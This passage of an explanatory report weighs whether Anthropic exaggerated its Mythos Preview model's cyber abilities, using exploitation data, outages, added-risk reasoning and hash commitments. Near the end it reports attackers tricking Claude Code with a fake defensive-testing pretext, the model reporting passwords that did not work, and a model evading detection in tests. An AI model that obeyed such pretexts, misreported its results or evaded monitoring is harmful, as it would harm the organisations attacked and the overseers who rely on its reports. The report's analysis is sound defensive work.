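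The work doesn't grow as fast as the number of flaws, though. A bank installs Oracle's July update once, whether it contains 309 fixes or 1,449, although a larger update changes more code and so is more likely to break something. In June, FIRST's forecasters advised software makers to expect roughly double the work, but told teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load for the rest of the year. Only a small share of flaws needs urgent attention, and that share had not grown. But the forecasters were assuming 66,000 entries, so their expectation of a steady load may not have held past the summer.

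In November, several large organisations suffered failures within a week, and many people blamed hurried patching. The table lists the causes that the organisations or officials named, as reported in Gioino (2026), *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

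| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and Teams, in over 70 countries for almost 24 hours | Failed server upgrade, traced to a defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All US flights grounded for over four hours | Work to replace old copper wire, which overwhelmed an older system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Access to money and transfers | A software bug |
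| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Pay, iCloud and support | A faulty internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified messages | Patching after the PHP alert |

Only the last of these has an official explanation that involves a flaw found with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave that explanation, while the agency itself cited routine maintenance. Microsoft has not said what its network fix was for, so security patching could have played a part there too. The aviation failure started with cables and a router, and no one has shown that patching was involved.

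Senator Mark Warner said there was "good reason to believe" that the failures were side effects of making systems safer. Mark Giles, research director at the company behind Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about service outages, thinks the timing was mostly coincidence. People in the United States sent the site 6.4 million reports that week, four times the usual number. But Downdetector records a little more than one large outage a week on average, so chance alone would produce a week with four once or twice a year. Two other weeks in the previous year had even more.

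Large outages have also become rarer since about 2022. Downdetector can't identify what caused them, so Giles's figures don't rule out patching as a cause. But they do show that the cluster can be explained without it. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything".

### Attacks that no list can include

Google's count of zero-days includes only detected attacks, and a buyer who wants to keep an exploit secret for years will use it sparingly. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro, sees two possible reasons why zero-day attacks have risen only slightly. Either AI is not yet good at finding important new flaws, or attackers are finding plenty and hiding them. He thinks the second is less likely because so many researchers are also searching with AI.

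The first explanation looks weak after the finds in PHP, WordPress and Firefox. The second gets some support from the early attempt to exploit the PHP flaws, which came to light only because Amazon's decoy happened to record it. A third possibility is that most attackers still don't need zero-days, as Hutchins and Elze argue.

Exploitation records also can't include the attacks that restricted access prevented. If Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview, we would expect little rise in exploitation during the spring, because criminals could not use it. We would expect the same if the model had never been very dangerous. The quiet months therefore don't prove that Hotz was right or that Anthropic's caution worked.

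The months after July should be a better test, because by then OpenAI was selling a model with an exploit score similar to Mythos Preview's and Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3. Anthropic's defenders would predict a rise like the jump to 22 zero-days in August, but that is only one month of data. Neither model was equivalent to an unrestricted Mythos Preview, since OpenAI's had safeguards and Kimi K3 was much worse at writing exploits.

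Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 304 had been public for more than a month before anyone saw attackers using them. The median delay between publication and first observed exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Business Standard quotes Alexander Leslie of Recorded Future as saying that attackers now take an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw, down from 72 in 2025. He must be measuring something else, perhaps only the flaws that attackers rush to use.

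Attackers will therefore begin exploiting some of the flaws disclosed in the autumn only in 2027 or later. Other flaws have not yet appeared on the public lists, since by September only about a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached maintainers, according to Garrity. In an early November speech quoted by Whitehouse, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Google's published count of exploited flaws ends in August.

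## What would count as exaggeration

People who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating may mean that Mythos Preview did less than the company reported, that existing tools could already do the same, that releasing it would do little harm, or that Anthropic was wrong to keep it from the public. Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't bear on the others. Hotz's argument that flaws are easy to find, for instance, bears mainly on whether existing tools could do the same. A model could do everything its maker reported and still add nothing to what criminals can already buy. Withholding a very dangerous model could also be a mistake if defenders needed it more than attackers did.

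| Claim | What would show exaggeration |
|---|---|
| What the model did | Reported flaws turn out to be false, or much less serious than the company said |
| How far it exceeds existing tools | A model already on sale does the same work with the same money and set-up |
| How much harm will follow | Equally capable models become widely available and attacks barely increase |
| Restricting access is the right response | Criminals get an equivalent just as soon anyway, or the restriction hurts defenders more than attackers |

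### What the model did

Most of what Anthropic reported has held up, since outside security firms judged 94 per cent of the findings they checked to be real, but it overstated how severe some of them were. In November Anthropic's dashboard compared the model's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and 88 per cent matched exactly. But the model rated 302 findings critical, the highest rating, and the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56 per cent. The overall figure is better because the model rated 1,128 findings high, one step below critical, and the firms agreed on 1,079 of them.

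In April, Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from 198 checked reports to over a thousand further critical flaws. At the firms' later rate, a thousand would fall to about 560. Anthropic explains that the firms know how each project rates its own flaws, while the model lacks that information. That is probably true, but the model also lacked it in April, when Carlini and colleagues made their estimate.

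A company can also exaggerate by choosing which true statements to publish. Schneier and Lie called the April examples "a highlight reel". For example, a reader had to reach the first footnote to learn that the target of the 181 Firefox exploits lacked the browser's sandbox.

### How far it exceeds existing tools

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complains that Anthropic's system card devotes seven of its 244 pages to the claim that the model is too dangerous to release, and that the word "fuzzer" appears on none of them. Nor do those pages compare the model with a baseline. This is partly unfair, because Carlini and colleagues published a comparison on the same day. But they compared Mythos Preview mainly with Anthropic's own earlier models, which measures one company's progress. To show how far it exceeded existing tools, Anthropic would have had to run good fuzzers, rival models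 and paid experts on the same programs for the same money.

Outsiders have since done some of that work, and their results support the claim about writing exploits much better than the claim about finding flaws. Project Glasswing's own members gave a similar account. Sharwood (2026) reported in *Anthropic to release Mythos-class models to the public* that the members found many bugs quickly, but few that people could not have found with enough time and resources.

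Anthropic had conceded much of this in April, when it advised defenders to start searching for vulnerabilities with the models already available. The whole article gave readers a fair idea of what was new, but the parts about thousands of flaws and a 27-year-old bug did not do so on their own.

### How much harm will follow

Carlini and colleagues warned that models like this one "could upend this tenuous equilibrium", meaning twenty years of fairly stable computer security. They gave no date or figure, so a year without a rise in attacks could not have proved them wrong. A forecast such as "Attackers will use twice as many flaws by next April" could have been. Cheng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, did make a testable forecast. They predicted that equally capable models would be widely available in six to twelve months, which turned out to be too cautious.

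Other people went much further than Anthropic. Small (2026) quoted the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who warned that the model could enable "biological weapons, chemical weapons, novel weapons we can't even envision". Anthropic's announcement prompted this warning, but the company had withheld the model because of what it could do to software, so it would be unfair to count the warning as Anthropic's exaggeration.

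The records of attacks cannot yet settle whether the warning was right, because Google's count ends soon after comparable models went on sale.

### Added risk

The argument about restricting access depends on added risk, the danger a model creates beyond what existing tools and people already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the idea standard in 2024 with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They called it marginal risk and were writing about models whose weights anyone can download. They asked how much such a model increases the risk to society compared with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Applied to any decision about releasing a model, it comes to this:

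added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The risk with the model and the risk without it both have to include everything else that attackers and defenders have at the time. Suppose thieves break into 100 libraries a year using stolen passwords and old exploits, and would break into 130 if a company released a certain model. The added risk is 30 break-ins a year, even if the thieves would use the model in all 130. If a rival product already on sale has raised the number to 120, the added risk is only 10. The added risk can also be negative, if the libraries' software suppliers would use the model to fix more flaws than the thieves could exploit.

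Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked anyone who claims that a model is dangerous to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence that the model adds to the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. They also applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and judged that open models added little risk there at the time.

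Anthropic's April case is strong on the threat and on evidence of ability, but weak on the existing risk, which Hutchins and Elze emphasise. Its researchers did not estimate how many attacks criminals were already carrying out with stolen passwords and old flaws.

In April no model on public sale could reliably write exploits for hardened software, so releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards would probably have added substantial risk. Releasing a version that could only find flaws would have added much less, because cheaper models were already good at finding them. That baseline changed quickly. Within ten days OpenAI had restricted access to a model of its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and by mid-May GPT-5.5 was on general sale.

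By August, criminals could buy GPT-5.6 Sol, which had safeguards, or download Kimi K3, which was far worse at writing exploits. An unrestricted Mythos Preview would therefore still have given them something they could not easily get elsewhere, but a version with working safeguards would have added little.

Added risk can mislead policymakers because, if every company counts its rivals' products as part of the baseline, each new release looks nearly harmless while the total danger keeps growing. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed the company, subject to conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is reasonable for one company deciding alone, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for all of them.

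### How access changed

Anthropic has loosened its restrictions in stages. At first, Project Glasswing's members believed they had to keep almost everything secret, according to Gizmodo. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter that no contract should stop anyone from "warning others" about urgent risks. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let members share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, as long as they followed the usual disclosure rules, Quartz (2026) reported. For about five weeks, a bank that found a flaw in a supplier's program may have been unsure whether it could tell the supplier's other customers.

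Later that month Anthropic said it intended to sell models as strong as Mythos to the public once it could make them safe. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations and released a successor, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better. By November the public could use Fable, a version that redirects exploit-writing requests to an older, weaker model. This is close to the eventual goal Carlini and colleagues described in April.

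Defenders therefore had about three months before anyone else sold a model with a similar exploit score. Large organisations that could search and repair their own code used the time well. Epoch AI found that disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a partner that sells security products, said Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Older models could probably have found some of these flaws.

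Volunteers benefited much less from the delay. By late August, maintainers had patched only 421 of the 26,153 flaws that Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found, according to figures Garrity took from the dashboard. A longer delay would have helped them only if somebody had also paid for the repairs.

Withholding the model also kept it from some defenders who needed it. Schneier and Lie argued on Schneier on Security that Mythos would probably do worst on unusual software, such as medical devices and regional banks' systems, because its training included little of it. An attacker who knew the field could make up for that weakness, and so could a hospital engineer, but the engineer had no access to the model in April.

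Anthropic now seems to expect less benefit from keeping flaws secret. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws the company reports from January 2027 onward. Anthropic will aim to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 days, or as soon as a patch appears. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. The shorter deadlines make sense if other people are likely to find the same flaws soon, but they put more pressure on volunteers who could not keep up with the longer ones.

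### The charge of motive

Many of the harshest critics have questioned Anthropic's motives for giving its warning. Small reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company in April of "regulatory capture", which here means using fear to obtain rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals cannot. Sacks has long described Anthropic's warnings as scare tactics that double as marketing, though he conceded that the concern about cybersecurity had more substance than most.

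Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had made the same charge in November 2025. After Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to an Anthropic report about Chinese hackers, LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him and aimed to regulate open models out of existence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, published three reasons for scepticism about the Mythos announcement within ten days of it.

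In May, Schneier offered a more specific motive in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, published on Schneier on Security. He argues that withholding the model "makes a virtue out of necessity", because Mythos is very expensive to run and Anthropic did not seem to have the computing power for a general release. He adds that hinting at abilities without proving them would raise the company's valuation.

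A lab's commercial motive to exaggerate doesn't settle whether its claims are true, but it is a good reason to look for evidence before relying on them. The motive matters most for claims that nobody else can check, which in April included those about nearly all of the unpublished flaws.

The critics have interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, published open models and stood to lose if governments restricted them. Sacks is a technology investor who has campaigned against much of the regulation that Anthropic supports. AISLE, whose results sceptics quote most, sells a competing way to find flaws. A motive isn't enough to dismiss a claim, because that standard would rule out most of what both sides have said.

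Independent tests are a better guide. Tests by Britain's AISI support Anthropic's claims about how much the model could do by itself, but also the critics' claims about how quickly rivals caught up.

Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, which fits Schneier's view that it was expensive to run. But if a shortage of computing power had been the only reason for the restriction, Anthropic would have had no need to block exploit-writing in the version it later sold to the public. In April, the company could easily have been both short of computing power and worried about misuse. A company in that position would have made the same decision, and its announcement would naturally have mentioned the worry about misuse first.

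### Schneier from April to November

Schneier's views are useful here because he kept writing about the subject as the evidence came in. In April, he and Lie objected to the decision to hold the model back but still called it "evidence of seriousness". They asked for independent audits, for error rates to be published and for researchers to be given funded access.

By May he was harsher about Anthropic's motives but also plainer about the danger. He wrote that "the truth is scary" because models from several companies were getting very good at finding and exploiting flaws. He expected the short term to be more dangerous, since finding and exploiting a flaw seemed easier than finding and fixing one, but he expected defenders to have the advantage in the end.

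In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, posted on 2 November, Schneier (2026) quoted a comment that 3 per cent of all critical software flaws ever recorded were found in the previous month. The commenter expected about 100,000 new flaws over the year, which would raise the all-time total by about 26 per cent. Schneier added only, "Yes. It is a new world out there."

His doubts had been about Anthropic, which the November post does not mention, so the post is not evidence that he now sides with the company. The count in the comment he endorsed includes flaws found by everyone, and few of them are credited to Anthropic. He became more alarmed about AI in general as the year went on. He seems to have given up only the uncertainty he and Lie expressed in April about how much of an advance the new models were.

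### Fifteen sealed documents

Anthropic published hashes in April to answer the charge that nobody could check its claims. The student who found the library's flaw could do the same by running her report through a public formula and posting the resulting 56-character string. Changing one comma in the report would produce a completely different string, and nobody can work out the report from the string or write a second report that produces the same one.

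If the report she later publishes matches the string, she had that file when she posted the string. A match does not prove that the flaw was real or serious, or that she found it without help. Even an empty file can produce a match. She could also post fifty strings and later publish only the reports that turned out well.

The April article contains 15 hashes. They cover attacks on web browsers, ways for an ordinary user to take over a computer, three flaws in cryptography libraries, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and several others. Anthropic's 135-day limit ran out on 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement.

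In July the article still showed only hashes for all 15. This did not necessarily break Anthropic's promise, because the company had not said when it reported each flaw. One disclosure does look slow, though. Carlini and colleagues wrote that a flaw in a cryptography library, which let attackers get around certificate checks, had become public that morning. Anthropic's policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, which would put the details in late May.

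The April hashes do not appear on the dashboard of 2 November, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has published the files behind any of them. An outsider cannot look the hashes up in the company's newer list, because that list uses a longer type of hash and a different document format. But some of the flaws have probably become public under other names. The dashboard now lists a flaw in Firecracker, software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, that closely matches April's description. It also lists a FreeBSD flaw that lets an ordinary user take control of the machine, as promised in April's article, and a certificate flaw in the Botan library. This makes it unlikely that those files were empty, but only the original files would prove it, and Anthropic could easily publish them.

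The newer list, which Anthropic calls a ledger, had 7,349 entries by November and is better designed. According to Anthropic, each sealed file includes the model's severity rating at the time, so the company cannot quietly lower a rating after a maintainer objects. Anthropic never deletes a hash, so outsiders can count how many findings it has withdrawn. But if it withdraws a finding before publishing it, outsiders may never learn what the finding was. The date on each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so outsiders need saved copies of the page to prove when it appeared.

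In June, Garrity counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by the 90-day deadline, and 168 more that would reach it within a month. The ledger then listed 27 fixed flaws, and it got no substantial update until late August, when the number rose to 202.

### Earlier warnings

Sceptics often compare the Mythos announcement with OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. One reader of Schneier's blog called the two claims "nearly identical". GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young computer scientists from Brown University had built their own copy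 with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI overstated the danger of GPT-2. Several years later, much stronger models did cause some of the harm it had described, including the flood of made-up reports that ended curl's bug bounty. The comparison with Mythos is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had to imagine how people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic had working exploits. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, now runs Anthropic, so the similarity between the two decisions may not be a coincidence.

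Anthropic's warning of November 2025 is a closer comparison. It reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. It also admitted that the model had sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

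Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could use to check the story or look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could make a model obey them so readily when ordinary users could not. Beaumont said that the attackers had invented nothing. Anthropic first reported that the attackers had sent thousands of requests a second, but had to correct this to thousands in total.

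A year later, both sides look partly right. Google has found a criminal's server running agents that write and launch exploits, so Anthropic was right that attackers would hand most of the work to AI. But when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined attacks by agents, it found that they used only old weaknesses, as Beaumont would have expected. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have confirmed the figure of 80 to 90 per cent.

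OpenAI gave a more general warning in December 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that the company expected its coming models to reach "high", the second-highest level on its own risk scale. Its evidence was a rise in scores on a set of hacking puzzles, from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI did not say when the first such model would arrive. It was also privately testing Aardvark, a tool for finding flaws, so it too had a commercial interest.

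The forecast came true quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first "high" model for cybersecurity, though as a precaution and on its own scale. By December OpenAI's newest models were solving a British test network that the testers had expected to remain unsolved through the year.

The reassurance that came with the warning has held up less well. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the danger came mainly from models working for long periods, and that defenders would easily catch such brute-force attacks in "any defended environment". Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra evaded detection about half the time in Irregular's short tests.
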